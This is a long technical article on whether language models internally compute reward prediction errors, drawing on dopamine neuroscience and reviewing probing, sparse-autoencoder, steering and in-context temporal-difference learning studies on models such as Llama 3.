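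The expectations can also come from inference. *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors* (Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum, 2016) tested a cue that had never been paired with reward. Rats learned that this cue led to a second cue, and only later that the second cue led to food. Their dopamine neurons then responded to the first cue as well. A basic TD learner would not show this response, because it changes a cue's value only when it experiences what follows that cue. The result is consistent with dopamine signalling a prediction error, but it requires a predictor that can infer a cue's value from learned links between cues.

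Distributional coding, which researchers from DeepMind and Harvard proposed in 2020, changes the theory in another way. Instead of one shared expectation, each neuron may have its own. Suppose a cell scales positive errors by α⁺ and negative errors by α⁻, and the reward is either 0 or 10 with equal chances. Its expectation V stops changing when the upward and downward updates balance:

α⁺(10 − V) = α⁻V, so V = 10α⁺ / (α⁺ + α⁻).

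A cell that weights positive and negative errors equally settles at a prediction of 5. One that weights positive errors three times as heavily settles at 7.5, and one that weights negative errors three times as heavily settles at 2.5. A reward of 5 then produces a negative error in the optimistic cell, which predicted 7.5, and a positive error in the pessimistic cell, which predicted 2.5. Together, the cells represent the whole range of likely rewards instead of only the average.

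Recordings from mice fitted this idea. Cells differed in how large a reward had to be before they switched from a dip to a burst, and those that switched at larger rewards also tended to respond more steeply to positive errors. If the theory is right, a cell that fires when others pause may still be signalling a prediction error, measured against a different expectation.

### Common ground, and the weaker tests

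Both sides agree that, in simple tasks, the fast responses of many dopamine neurons depend on how a reward compares with what came before it, and that artificial bursts of dopamine activity can make an animal learn. Even ANCCR involves a difference between the values of the current and previous states. Uchida told Mesa that his group does not claim that all reward learning depends on TD learning, or even on dopamine.

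Some of the best-known evidence is less decisive than it first looked. The burst, its move to the cue and the omission dip rule out a plain reward signal, but ANCCR can produce all three. The 2013 stimulation experiment also has a simpler explanation. Animals will work for dopamine stimulation, so it may have acted as an extra reward, which would have created a prediction error and allowed learning even if dopamine is not itself the error signal. A signal that climbs towards a reward, in a brain or a language model, could represent either value or prediction error, so dopamine ramps are not the direct evidence for value they once seemed to be. Distinguishing the two requires changing how fast the value rises.

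## Which tests a language model's signal would have to pass

The logic of the dopamine experiments carries over to language models. Researchers look for a situation in which a prediction error should behave differently from some other quantity, then check which of the two the activations match. Unlike neuroscientists, they can read every activation, rerun a prompt as often as they like and change one word at a time. But activations contain a lot of information about the text, so many things in them besides a prediction error could change when something good happens unexpectedly.

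The table turns the animal tests into criteria for activations. Salience here means how much an event stands out, whether good or bad. Confidence means how sure the model is about what comes next.

| Test | What a prediction error should do | Rival it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Same expectation, different outcomes | Be higher after success than after failure | Value, where the signal only repeats the earlier expectation |
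| Same outcome, different expectations | Be lower when success was more likely | Reward received, or a general sense of good or bad |
| Different expectations, for successes and failures separately | Shift in the same direction both times | Surprisal and salience |
| Outcomes the model already knew for certain | Be the same for good and bad, large and small | Reward received and salience |
| Same odds, larger stakes | Grow with the stakes | Surprisal |
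| Different expectations, equal uncertainty | Still differ | Confidence |
| A promising cue, then a wait | Jump at the cue and fall back | Value, or a lasting good mood |

Neuroscientists have had trouble distinguishing reward prediction errors from salience. The feedback-related negativity is a brain wave that appears about a quarter of a second after people learn how they did. Many researchers read it as a reward prediction error because it is larger when the outcome is worse than expected. But Gu, Hu and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Activities Underlying the Feedback Express Salience Prediction Errors*, studied feedback about painful shocks as well as money, and interpreted the brain's response as a salience signal. *Feedback-Related Negativity and Frontal Midline Theta Reflect Dissociable Processing of Reinforcement* cites recordings showing that even dopamine cells vary, with some populations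 signaling signed errors, some unsigned errors, and some both.

Surprisal is probably the most serious alternative explanation for a language model's signal, because language models are pretrained to predict the next token. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that Llama-3.1-70B internally represents how unlikely the latest token was, given the model's prediction. An unexpected reward is also an unlikely token, so this representation should respond to it even if the model has no reward prediction error.

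### Two cues and four outcomes

Suppose a prompt gives a blue card a 25% chance of winning and a green card a 75% chance, then names a card and its result. A win is worth 1 point and a loss is worth 0, so the expected score is 0.25 for blue and 0.75 for green. The signed error is the actual score minus the expected score, and the unsigned error is its absolute value. Surprisal is −log₂ p, where p is the probability of the result that occurred.

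| Card | Result | Signed error | Unsigned error | Reward | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue (0.25) | Win | +0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 2 |
| Green (0.75) | Win | +0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.415 |
| Blue (0.25) | Loss | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.415 |
| Green (0.75) | Loss | −0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 2 |

Comparing the two wins helps distinguish a prediction-error signal from a reward signal. Both wins earn 1 point, so a signal that only tracks reward should be the same for both, while a prediction error should be 0.5 higher for the blue card. But surprisal and unsigned error are also higher for the blue card, so this comparison can't rule them out.

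The two losses can distinguish surprisal from signed error. Surprisal is higher when the green card loses than when the blue card loses, but the signed error is lower. Researchers need to test the wins as well as the losses, because they don't know a signal's sign in advance. A direction in the residual stream could represent the error with its sign reversed, and it would then look just like surprisal if they tested only losses. Switching from blue to green lowers the signed error by 0.5 for both wins and losses, whereas it lowers surprisal by about 1.6 bits for wins and raises it by the same amount for losses.

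A signal that carries only the negative of the earlier expectation would also fall by 0.5 in both pairs. To rule this out, researchers have to compare a win and a loss with the same card, where the error differs by 1 but the earlier expectation is the same.

The probabilities 0.25 and 0.75 also control for confidence. With either card, one result has a probability of 0.25 and the other 0.75, so the entropy, or average surprisal, is 0.811 bits for both. If the probabilities were 0.5 and 0.9, the model would be less sure about one card than the other, and a difference between the cards could reflect confidence.

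Surprisal can look even more like a prediction error if a model subtracts its average from it. Asvin G. and Lindsey used this difference, which they call excess surprise, to predict how a model's uncertainty changes from one token to the next. In the card game, excess surprise is 2 − 0.811 = 1.189 for the unlikely result and 0.415 − 0.811 = −0.396 for the likely one. It takes both signs and averages to zero, since 0.25 × 1.189 − 0.75 × 0.396 = 0, but it has nothing to do with reward, so these two properties are not enough to identify a reward prediction error.

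Changing the stakes separates unsigned error from surprisal, which the four original outcomes could not do. If a win is worth 10 points instead of 1, the signed and unsigned errors for a blue win both rise from 0.75 to 7.5, while the surprisal stays at 2 bits. A third card that wins 1 point half the time gives another way to tell unsigned error from signed error. The unsigned error would be 0.5 for both results, while the signed error would be +0.5 for a win and −0.5 for a loss.

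*An MEG signature corresponding to an axiomatic model of reward prediction error* describes a very similar game, in which 17 people chose between gambles that could win or lose £1. Pie charts showed the odds, so the players didn't have to learn them and the experimenters didn't have to guess what the players expected. About 200 milliseconds after the result, magnetic signals from the brain responded separately to whether the person had won and to how likely the result was. At about 320 milliseconds, a signal combined the two in the way a prediction error should. The win and loss signals that make up the feedback-related negativity, recorded at the same time, did not meet the conditions for a prediction error.

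A transformer could show a similar progression through its layers, with outcome and expectation separate in early layers and combined in later ones. Finding the combined signal only in layers after both separate signals appear would be more convincing than finding it in one layer picked for its high correlation.

### Running the game on a language model

The model's predictions may not match the probabilities stated in the prompt. If it gives the blue card a 40% chance of winning and the green card a 60% chance, the signed errors become +0.6, +0.4, −0.4 and −0.6, and the surprisals become 1.32 and 0.74 bits. Researchers can check by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to "win" and "loss" just before the result.

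The words in a prompt can also affect the activations. "Win" and "loss" are different tokens with different associations, so researchers should swap the colours of the cards and use neutral words for the results, with each word meaning success in half the prompts. The MEG experimenters likewise randomised which colour meant winning. It also helps to read the activations at a token that is identical in every prompt, such as the full stop after the result.

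The choice of token can also affect how easily a prediction error can be separated from an expectation of value. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) includes a game of repeated left-or-right choices, in which activations are read at the word "pick", just before the model's next choice. At that point the model needs estimates of its options' values, so a signal there may well mix the error from the last choice with the expectation for the next. Reading the activations at the result as well would help to separate them.

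A signal that passes all these tests could still be a representation of how a person would feel about the result. Language models are trained on many descriptions of people who expected to win and lost, and may have learned a concept of disappointment. Such a representation would be lowest when the green card loses and highest when the blue card wins, as a prediction error would be. Researchers could give the model an unusual goal, such as finishing with as few points as possible, to test whether the signal depends on the goal or on the usual associations of winning. But the model could also represent how a person with that goal would feel, so this test would not rule out the alternative. The remaining difference is in how the model uses the signal, which researchers can find out only by changing the signal.

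### Separating outcome from expectation

Most tasks are more complicated than the card game, with many cues and slowly changing expectations. For these tasks, researchers usually fit a learning model, calculate its TD errors, and look for activations that correlate with them. Such a correlation is weak evidence that the activations encode the error, because a signal that only tracks reward will also correlate with it.

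In the card game, suppose each card appears 400 times and wins as often as it should. There are 100 blue wins, 300 green wins, 300 blue losses and 100 green losses. The correlation between the reward and the signed error over these 800 results is 0.87, even though the reward ignores the card completely. When the expectations are accurate, the general formula is

correlation = √(1 − variance of expectation / variance of reward).

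Here the variance is 0.0625 for expectations and 0.25 for rewards, so the correlation is √0.75, or 0.87. The correlation gets closer to 1 as expectations vary less, so reward and error are hard to distinguish in a task where every cue predicts a similar reward.

The solution is to enter the outcome and the expectation separately in a regression:

signal = b₀ + b₁ × outcome + b₂ × expectation.

The error is the outcome minus the expectation, so a true error signal should have a positive b₁ for the outcome and a negative b₂ of the same size for the expectation. The rival explanations imply different patterns in these coefficients.

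| Signal | Weight on outcome (b₁) | Weight on expectation (b₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Signed error | +1 | −1 |
| Reward received | +1 | 0 |
| Earlier expectation | 0 | +1 |
| Updated expectation, with learning rate α | α | 1 − α |
| Surprisal or unsigned error | 0 | 0 |

The updated expectation is the learner's belief after seeing the result, V + α(R − V), where R is the reward. It is a likely false positive because it rises after a win, like a prediction error, but its weight on the earlier expectation is positive, not negative. Surprisal and unsigned error have zero weights in the card game because their effects on wins and losses cancel out. The regression detects them only if it also includes the product of outcome and expectation.

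For steps inside a response, the "outcome" is any reward received plus the discounted value of the new state. A signal that only tracks the new state's value can therefore be mistaken for an error signal. If the values before and after a step vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, the new value alone has a correlation of 0.5 with the TD error when γ is 1 and no reward has arrived. The regression should therefore include both values, and a TD error signal should show a positive weight on the new value and a negative weight on the old one.

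Rescaling the variables can distort the comparison of their weights. Analysts often divide each variable by its standard deviation, and in the card game the standard deviation is 0.5 for the reward and 0.25 for the expectation. A perfect error signal would then get weights of +0.5 and −0.25 and appear to fail the test. The outcome and the expectation therefore have to stay in the same units, such as points.

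Requiring equal weights is also stricter than the conditions in Caplin and Dean's *The Neuroeconomic Theory of Learning* (2007), which a signal that levels off for large errors could still meet. If the weights have opposite signs but different sizes, the signal may be a distorted error or a mixture of error and reward. The four averages in the card game are then more informative than the regression.

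In brain imaging, the analysis itself can easily create what looks like a prediction error. The review *Impact of appetitive and aversive outcomes on brain responses* explains how this could happen in a region that responds only to electric shocks. If the analysis uses one term for all outcomes, whether or not a shock came, that term will settle somewhere between the region's responses to the two outcomes. The remaining signal is positive when a shock comes and negative when it doesn't, as a prediction error could be. Subtracting a language model's average activation at the result token would have the same effect on a signal that only tracks reward.

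*Psychophysiological Outcome Responses in Human Pavlovian Fear Conditioning* (Liu, Linnell and Bach, 2026) gives an example of signals that respond to outcomes but fail the further tests. The researchers measured sweating, pupil size, heartbeat and breathing while people received electric shocks. In eight earlier studies with 264 participants and a new one with 29, all four measures differed depending on whether a shock came. But in the new study, where the chance of a shock was 20%, 50% or 80%, none of them rose or fell steadily with that chance, as a signed or an unsigned error should.

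Liu and colleagues tested conditions of this kind because correlating a signal with a fitted learning model requires strong assumptions about how people learn. Different learning models can also produce errors that correlate highly with each other, so a good fit to one model does not show that it is the right one.

Outcome and expectation are often correlated, which makes their separate weights hard to estimate. Erdeniz, Rohe and colleagues (2013), in *A simple solution for model comparison in bold imaging*, treat reward and prediction error as a special case of this problem in brain scans. In the 800 results above, the correlation between outcome and expectation is 0.5. With a language model, researchers can bring it to zero by showing all four combinations equally often, each in a separate prompt. This works because a frozen model carries nothing over from one prompt to the next, whereas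 an animal would soon learn that the blue card now wins half the time.

### What a probe can and cannot show

A probe trained to predict the signed error might pass every test so far even if the model never computes one. Suppose the vector at the last token contains the outcome R along one direction u and the expectation V along another direction v. If u and v have length 1 and are at right angles, then

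(u − v) · h = R − V,

where h is the vector. A simple linear probe can learn u − v and read out the error perfectly. But the model may use R to write about the result and V to describe the card, and never subtract one from the other.

The same thing can happen across tokens. If the model stores the value of a proof before a step at one token and the value after it at another, a researcher can read both with a value probe and subtract them. The result will be an excellent estimate of the TD error, but the researcher, rather than the model, will have computed it. Xu and colleagues avoid this by training their TD-error probe on the vector at a single token. That vector can also contain information about earlier tokens, so their method does not rule out the first problem.

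Even an untrained network can pass some probing tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" brain regions because they had not corrected for the number of places they looked. The paper reports a similar experiment in which a probe on BERT, an early language model, told positive from negative film reviews better than chance even though the model's weights were random. Random weights scramble the words of a text but do not erase them, so a probe can still learn from them. In the card game, a probe needs only the name of the card and the result.

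Searching many features can also turn up a strong correlation by chance. A sparse autoencoder may have 16,000 features, and researchers tend to report the one that correlates best with the error. If every feature were pure noise and the task had 200 independent steps, the best one would still have a correlation of about 0.3. Searching 80 layers with that many features each would raise it to about 0.35. With 20,000 independent steps, the best of 16,000 noise features would reach only about 0.03, so collecting more data solves this problem.

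A feature can really correlate with the error but only because it tracks something else, such as the reward, and more data does not fix this. The best match among thousands of features may be the reward feature that happens to suit the task. Choosing the feature on half of the data and measuring its correlation on the other half removes the effect of luck, but the reward feature will correlate just as well on the second half.

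Several controls make a probing result more convincing:

- Researchers can train the same probe on a copy of the model with random weights. If it does nearly as well, the result says little about what the model learned.
- They can give each card a made-up value and train the probe to predict errors based on it. If the probe learns these as easily as the real ones, its own flexibility explains much of its success.
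- They can compare the signal with strong, simple alternatives, such as the reward, the value and the surprisal of the last token.
- They can fix the probe or feature on one task and test it on another with different words, odds and rewards.

The last control is particularly demanding. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes a case where individual neurons in BERT seemed to have clear meanings only because researchers had looked at them on one dataset. A probe trained on only two cards and two results can learn any four numbers, one for each combination. It would have to learn something more general to give the correct prediction errors for a new cue with a 10% chance of success, or for a coding task where the outcome is a test report.

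A single SAE feature can also miss half of a real signal. Demircan and colleagues, like many others, used SAEs whose features cannot go below zero, so a feature may represent positive errors well but stay at zero for all negative ones. Dopamine cells have a similar limit, because they have little room to fire less. Researchers should look for a second feature that represents negative errors before concluding that the model doesn't represent them.

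### Changing the signal

Ablation and steering can show whether the model uses what a probe reads, which is not safe to assume. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that Llama-3.1-70B has clear representations of the entropy of its own predictions, but steering the activations along them barely changed that entropy. Steering along the representation of surprise did change it, with higher surprise making the model's next predictions less certain and lower surprise making them more certain.

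Steering could also distinguish a prediction error from surprise or general mood, if the model has to learn the odds from a series of results in the prompt. For example, if the model currently gives the blue card a 25% chance of winning and updates this estimate with a learning rate of 0.1, adding an error of +1 at the latest result should raise the estimate by 10 percentage points compared with no steering, whether the card has just won or lost. Increasing the surprise should instead make the model give the result more weight, raising the estimate after a win and lowering it after a loss. Improving the model's general mood should raise its estimate for the green card too, while adding a prediction error about the blue card should not change the green card's estimate.

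An error and an updated expectation are harder to distinguish by steering, because adding to either should raise later estimates, so the regression weights are more useful for telling them apart. Steering could also raise the model's stated odds just by making the word "win" more likely, without affecting anything the model has learned. Researchers should therefore also check its choices and its answers in different words.

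Ablating a signal may have little effect because other parts of the model compensate, so a null result does not prove that the model never uses the signal. A large effect is also ambiguous, because some coordinates of the residual stream have much larger values than others, and removing them damages almost everything a model does. Xu and colleagues mention this as a possible confound in their experiments. A good control removes coordinates or features that are about as large and as active as the ones under test. As their control, Demircan and colleagues used the features that correlated least with the error, which may include some that are rarely active.

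The evidence would be most convincing if removing a prediction-error signal made it harder for the model to adjust when a card's odds change, but did not affect its ability to recall the rules, report the last result or play a card whose odds the prompt states.

### Tests that do not carry over

Some of the best evidence about dopamine has no close equivalent in a language model. Dopamine activity dips when expected juice fails to arrive, which is convincing evidence of a prediction-error signal because nothing else happens at that moment. A transformer can't register time passing between tokens, so text has to indicate that a reward is missing, for example "you get 0 points" or the start of the next round. That text can affect the activations for other reasons.

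The gradual shift of the burst from the reward back to the cue is not a good test for a language model either. A simple TD learner needs many trials to pass information backwards, whereas a transformer can use every earlier result in its prompt and estimate a card's chances by counting the wins. It might therefore respond at the cue after very few trials, with no movement through the steps in between. The lack of a gradual shift would not be evidence against a prediction error, but a model that can count wins can also learn the odds without computing one.

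The most important dopamine test that cannot be repeated in a frozen language model is whether stimulation causes learning. When experimenters trigger a burst of dopamine at the right moment, the animal behaves differently later because the burst has changed the connections in its brain. Steering a frozen model changes its activations but not its weights, so it can influence what the model writes for the rest of the prompt but not how it responds to a new one.

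During reinforcement learning, a pattern in the model's activations could match the reward prediction error perfectly and still not be the signal that trains the model. Steering the model would change which responses it writes, and so what it learns from, but the training program would still base each update on the advantage.

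## Temporal-difference learning inside the prompt

When a prompt records a language model's past choices and the points they earned, the model's later choices often earn more, even though its weights stay the same. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning. One explanation is that the network runs a learning algorithm as it processes the prompt. If that algorithm is temporal-difference (TD) learning, the network's activations should contain TD errors.

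### How a transformer can compute TD errors

Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a transformer can do this by writing down weights that make it happen. Their network reads a record of moves from state to state and estimates how much future reward to expect from a given state. A list of numbers φ describes each state, and the estimated value is V(s) = w·φ. The entries of w start at zero and are separate from the network's own weights, which stay fixed. One TD update over the whole record is

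w ← w + Σ (R + γw·φ′ − w·φ)φ,

where R is the reward for a move, φ′ describes the state it leads to, and the sum covers every move in the record. The part in brackets is the TD error. Each layer of the network performs one update, so a 15-layer network performs 15.

For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and the record shows a single trip from A to B to the end, with a reward of 1 after B. A and B each have their own entry in w, and that entry is the state's estimated value.

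| Layer | V(A) before | V(B) before | Error for leaving A | Error for leaving B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 | 0 |

Layer 1 raises B's value to 1 because B was better than expected. Layer 2 then raises A's value to 0.9 because A leads to B, which now has a higher value. In layer 3 the estimates are right, so the errors are zero. Wang and colleagues' original version divides each update by the number of moves in the record, so it approaches the same values in smaller steps.

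The error moves backwards from B to A across the layers in a single reading. In the 1997 model of dopamine, the same movement happens over many trials. In a longer chain, the error would move back one state per layer. A researcher looking for this shift in a transformer should therefore compare layers as well as trials.

Each move has a column of numbers containing φ, γφ′ and R, and an extra column describes the state whose value the network has to estimate. The layers change only the bottom number in each column. For a move, this number starts as R. After each layer it equals R + γw·φ′ − w·φ, the TD error under the current estimates, although the network never stores w. To update it, the layer adds up the errors of all the moves, giving more weight to moves from similar states. In the extra column, the same operation builds up the negative of the value estimate.

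This is a clear case of an internal prediction-error signal, because the error is a single coordinate of the residual stream and later layers use it to improve the estimate. But in this construction, each move's column can draw on every other move's column, including later ones. In the example, A's column gets its error of 0.9 from B's column, which comes after it. In an ordinary language model, each token can draw only on earlier text, so the model would have to do this part of the calculation at a later token, perhaps when A next appears.

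The construction also puts the state, the next state and the reward in the same column of the network's input, whereas a language model has to extract them from ordinary sentences.

### Whether training finds these weights

A transformer could have the capacity for TD learning and never acquire it. Wang and colleagues tested whether training would produce it by training a small three-layer network, with every weight free to change, to estimate values in 4,000 randomly generated tasks. The network could have learned other methods, but its average weights over 30 runs closely matched the ones they had written down for TD learning, apart from overall scale. In-context TD learning did not appear when the state descriptions or the moves between states were the same in every task.

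The theory of why training leads to these weights is much weaker. It covers only a one-layer network, and shows that once the weights have a certain form, the average training update keeps them in that form. It does not show that training produces that form in the first place. A one-layer network also makes its only update while w is zero, when R + γw·φ′ − w·φ is just R, so it never compares a reward with an expectation and does not need a prediction error.

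Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025) extended the theory to deep networks in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. They proved that the average training update at the TD weights shrinks to zero as the number of layers grows without limit. Their training loss is the size of that average update, so the TD weights are a global minimiser of the loss in this limit. Training would tend to stay at these weights if it reached them, but it might not reach them, and other weights might have the same property.

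The proof needs several assumptions:

- The attention is linear, meaning that it leaves out the softmax function that real transformers use to turn attention scores into proportions.
- All the layers share the same weights.
- Many of the weights stay fixed at zero or one.
- The prompt lists every state exactly once, together with the average of the states that could follow it, instead of a sample of actual moves.

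The experiments in the same paper are more informative about what training does. Wang, Chandra and Zhang trained 30-layer networks on 20,000 tasks in each of 20 runs. One version of the training algorithm used TD errors. The other used Monte Carlo returns, so it compared the network's estimate with the total reward that followed and computed no TD error. Both versions produced the TD weights. The learning algorithm inside a network can therefore differ from the one that trained it, so a TD error inside a language model would not have to copy anything in the trainer's program.

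*Beyond Linear Attention* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes some of these restrictions with a similar network that uses the softmax function. The network adds up the TD errors in proportion to its attention weights, so a state's value estimate is updated most by moves that began in similar states. The proof that the estimates improve with depth requires most of each state's attention to go to earlier visits to that same state. When γ is 0.9, the share must be more than 95%. The network also needs a component that moves information from each column to the one before it, which is again backwards in the text.

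*Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) shows that one linear-attention layer can carry out the updates of SARSA and actor-critic, two methods that use TD errors to improve an agent's choices as well as to estimate values. Liang and Lai also proved that training reaches suitable weights if it starts close enough to them. However, they trained the network to reproduce the output of these updates, so it is less surprising that it learned them.

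All of this makes TD errors in a language model plausible, but it is weak evidence about whether a model trained to predict ordinary text would have them, because nobody trained that model to estimate values.

### Llama 3 and the two-step game

Demircan and colleagues found the first evidence from such a model in Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. In their main game, the model picks left or right and reaches an apple or an orange, which earns no points. It then picks left or right again and earns some points. The model played 100 games of 30 episodes each. Choices in the first seven episodes of each game were random, to show it some of the options. The 70B model scored well above chance and often found the best route, while the smaller Llama 3 8B did no better than chance.

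Demircan and colleagues compared its choices with those of several simple learners. One was Q-learning, a form of TD learning that estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s. After each step, it changes the estimate by a learning rate times the TD error

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where the maximum is over the actions available in the next state. Another was a short-sighted version with γ set to zero, which considers only the immediate reward. Since the first pick always earns nothing, the short-sighted learner never comes to prefer left or right there. Q-learning does, because it passes the later points back to the first pick.

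Q-learning predicted Llama's choices better than the short-sighted learner did, with a negative log-likelihood of 2,729 against 2,864 (lower is better). The difference is only about 5%, but it was statistically significant across the 100 games (p = 0.001), according to the version published at the ICLR conference in 2025. A third learner that repeated its earlier choices did worse than chance.

This is good evidence that the model takes later points into account when making its first pick. It is weaker evidence for TD learning, because a learner could also come to prefer the better first pick by averaging the final scores that followed each one, without computing TD errors. The comparison did not include such a learner.

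Demircan and colleagues then trained an SAE on each of the model's 80 layers, using 18,000 activation vectors from the game and from two variants in which the points or the effects of the first pick changed halfway through. They searched for features that correlated with the Q-learner's TD errors. The best one, in layer 34, had a correlation of 0.58, so it accounted for about a third of the variation in those errors.

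Demircan and colleagues selected this feature from more than a million candidates, but with so much data, luck alone is very unlikely to produce a correlation of 0.58. The feature could still track only the reward, which correlated even more strongly with the error in the card game. They did not estimate separate weights for the outcome and the expectation, so they could not rule this out.

The feature jumped when the rules of the game changed, as a TD error should. But the change also makes the next result improbable, so a surprisal signal would jump too.

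To test whether the model used the feature, they set it to zero before each choice. The model's scores fell and its choices became less like Q-learning. Zeroing the feature in the same layer that correlated least with the TD error did not make its choices less like Q-learning. When they multiplied the TD feature by −10, features in later layers matched both Q-values and TD errors less well.

The ablation shows that the model needs the feature to play well, but not what the feature represents. Removing a feature that represented the latest reward or the value of each option would also make the model play worse. Multiplying the feature by −10 provides weaker evidence than the ablation because it is a large disturbance, and Demircan and colleagues compared its effects only with the undisturbed model.

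### Predicting another learner's moves

In the second task, Llama read the histories of 50 Q-learning agents, each finding its way across a 5 × 5 grid, and predicted their next moves rather than making choices of its own. An agent got +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for every other move.

Here the SAE features matched the TD errors more closely. Demircan and colleagues picked four features from different layers, all in layer 40 or later with correlations of at least 0.75, and set them to zero together. Llama became significantly worse at predicting the agents' moves, while removing the least correlated features from the same layers made very little difference.

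The task has an advantage over the two-step game because the experimenters know exactly which TD errors each agent computed and do not have to infer them from Llama's choices. But these are the agents' errors, so Llama could represent them as facts about a learner it is reading about, without using them to learn anything itself.

Control prompts showed that the rewards affected Llama's predictions. Llama predicted the same moves better with the true rewards than with random ones. Deleting the rewards made no difference while the agents were still exploring, but worsened the predictions later. Swapping the signs of the rewards had a smaller effect than deleting them. This is hard to reconcile with Llama learning from the rewards in the way the agents did, since swapped rewards should have taught it to avoid the goal. But the goal still stood out when it earned −1 and everything else earned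 +1, which may have been enough for Llama to predict where the agents were heading.

### A task without rewards

The third task had no rewards. Llama read a sequence of 401 words and predicted each next word. The words came from a random walk around 15 points, arranged in three groups with a few links between them. Each point had four neighbours, so the best possible accuracy was 25%. Llama reached 24.3%.

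TD learning can still be useful here. Instead of predicting future reward, a learner can predict how often it will visit each point in future, with later visits counting less. This set of predictions is called the successor representation. Its TD error is a list with one entry for each point:

δ = 1(s) + γM(s′) − M(s),

where M(s) is the list of visits expected from point s, and 1(s) is a list with a 1 for the current point and zeros elsewhere. If the walk moves to a point from which visits to "cake" are more likely than expected, the error for "cake" is positive, whether or not cake is a good thing to find.

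The activity of features in Llama had a correlation of up to 0.60 with these TD errors, compared with at most 0.18 for surprisal. This is the paper's strongest evidence that the supposed TD features do not simply register improbable words. A different method of comparing representations gave the same ranking.

The surprisal control has limits, though. Demircan and colleagues calculated surprisal by counting how often each point had followed another. This may differ from Llama's own surprisal, which they could have calculated from its next-word probabilities. More importantly, they ran the control in the one task without rewards. The features that matched reward-based TD errors came from separate SAEs trained on other tasks, and could still be signals of surprise.

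A feature that simply responds to the current word, such as "cake", could also match some of these errors quite well. Early in learning, M is close to zero, so the error is close to 1(s), which only encodes the walk's current position. Such a feature would not explain later errors, once M has grown, but it could account for some of the 0.60.

Llama's features also matched the successor representation itself better than they matched the table of probabilities for the next step (0.62 against 0.49). Demircan and colleagues took this as further evidence of TD learning. But if T is that table, the successor representation is

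M = I + γT + γ²T² + …,

where I is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A model could therefore arrive at something like M by blending together words that tend to appear a few steps apart, which attention is well suited to do. Finding M in the activations does not reveal how the model calculated it.

When Demircan and colleagues removed the best TD feature, in layer 64, accuracy fell from 24.3% to 18.9%, and the three groups of points became harder to distinguish in the next layer's activations. To remove the feature, they replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, which always loses some information. They controlled for this loss in the other two tasks by removing an unrelated feature, but they did not describe a similar control for the graph task, so some of the drop in accuracy may have come from the reconstruction.

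### Other models and simpler explanations

The original paper, from October 2024, studied only Llama models. The published version has the same main results and adds experiments on Google's Gemma-2-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B. Neither model played the two-step game as well as Llama, but the correlations between their features and the TD errors were similar. In the grid and graph tasks, the results closely matched Llama's. The findings are therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one model. However, the new experiments used the same comparisons as the original ones, so they don't help distinguish a TD error from other signals that correlate with it.

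The published version also tests a reviewer's simpler explanation, that the model might just repeat its actions from the best episode so far. In the two-step game, Q-learning predicted Llama's choices better than this rule did. In the 5 × 5 grid, the rule and Llama made very similar predictions, because every episode began in the same place and the agents' routes became repetitive.

Demircan and colleagues therefore tried a 7 × 7 grid with a random starting point in each episode. The memory rule's predictions stayed at about chance, while Llama learned to predict the agents' moves. Llama's features also matched Q-values better than they matched the rule's values, especially in the larger grid.

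These results are strong evidence that the model isn't simply remembering the best episode, but they don't rule out other methods that don't use TD errors. For example, the prompt in the original grid task gives the agent's position as coordinates. If the larger grid's prompt does the same, a model that had worked out where the goal was could predict moves towards it from anywhere by comparing the agent's coordinates with the goal's.

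The most important remaining gap is that every task had its own SAEs. The best features were in layer 34 for the two-step game, in layer 40 or later for the grid, and in layer 64 for the graph. They could all reflect one general error signal, or they could be three unrelated features that each happen to fit one task. Testing one feature, unchanged, on all three tasks would help show which. Demircan and colleagues acknowledge that their SAEs cannot identify such signals in arbitrary tasks, and suggest training more general ones on a large variety of reinforcement-learning problems.

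### How much the reward matters

In-context TD learning would require the model to learn from the rewards in its prompt. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) describes LLMs as "In-Context Reinforcement Learners" in its subtitle, but later experiments suggest that models may hardly use the rewards on more realistic tasks.

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, gave models their own earlier attempts at a task, each followed by its score. The tasks were a text-based science game and programming problems scored by the share of tests passed. Qwen-3.5-9B did better with this record in its prompt than without it. It improved almost as much when the researchers replaced the scores with random numbers, reversed them so that the worst attempts appeared to be the best, or removed them. Reversed scores led to slightly worse results on the programming problems, but these were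 still much better than the results with no record.

In this experiment, different scores could lead the model to make different attempts, which then became part of its record. Kwon and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment that kept the earlier attempts the same and changed only the scores. They tested six models on 30 problems from each of two programming benchmarks, for a total of 360 model-problem pairs.

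| Result | Combinations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement from the record | 213 | 59.2% |
| Improvement, but true scores no better than random or reversed ones | 133 | 36.9% |
| Improvement, and true scores better than both | 14 | 3.9% |

These figures probably understate the influence of the scores, because ties counted against them. If the model solved a problem every time with both true and random scores, that problem went into the second row. Even so, true scores beat both alternatives in only 14 of the 147 combinations where the record helped.

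Kwon and colleagues think the models mostly imitate what they see. Of the programs that Qwen-3.5-9B wrote, 16.3% matched one of the ten earlier attempts when the prompt left those attempts out, and 34.3% did when the prompt included them without scores. Seeing the worst attempt made the model more likely to write it again, and adding its low score reduced this effect by only about 14%.

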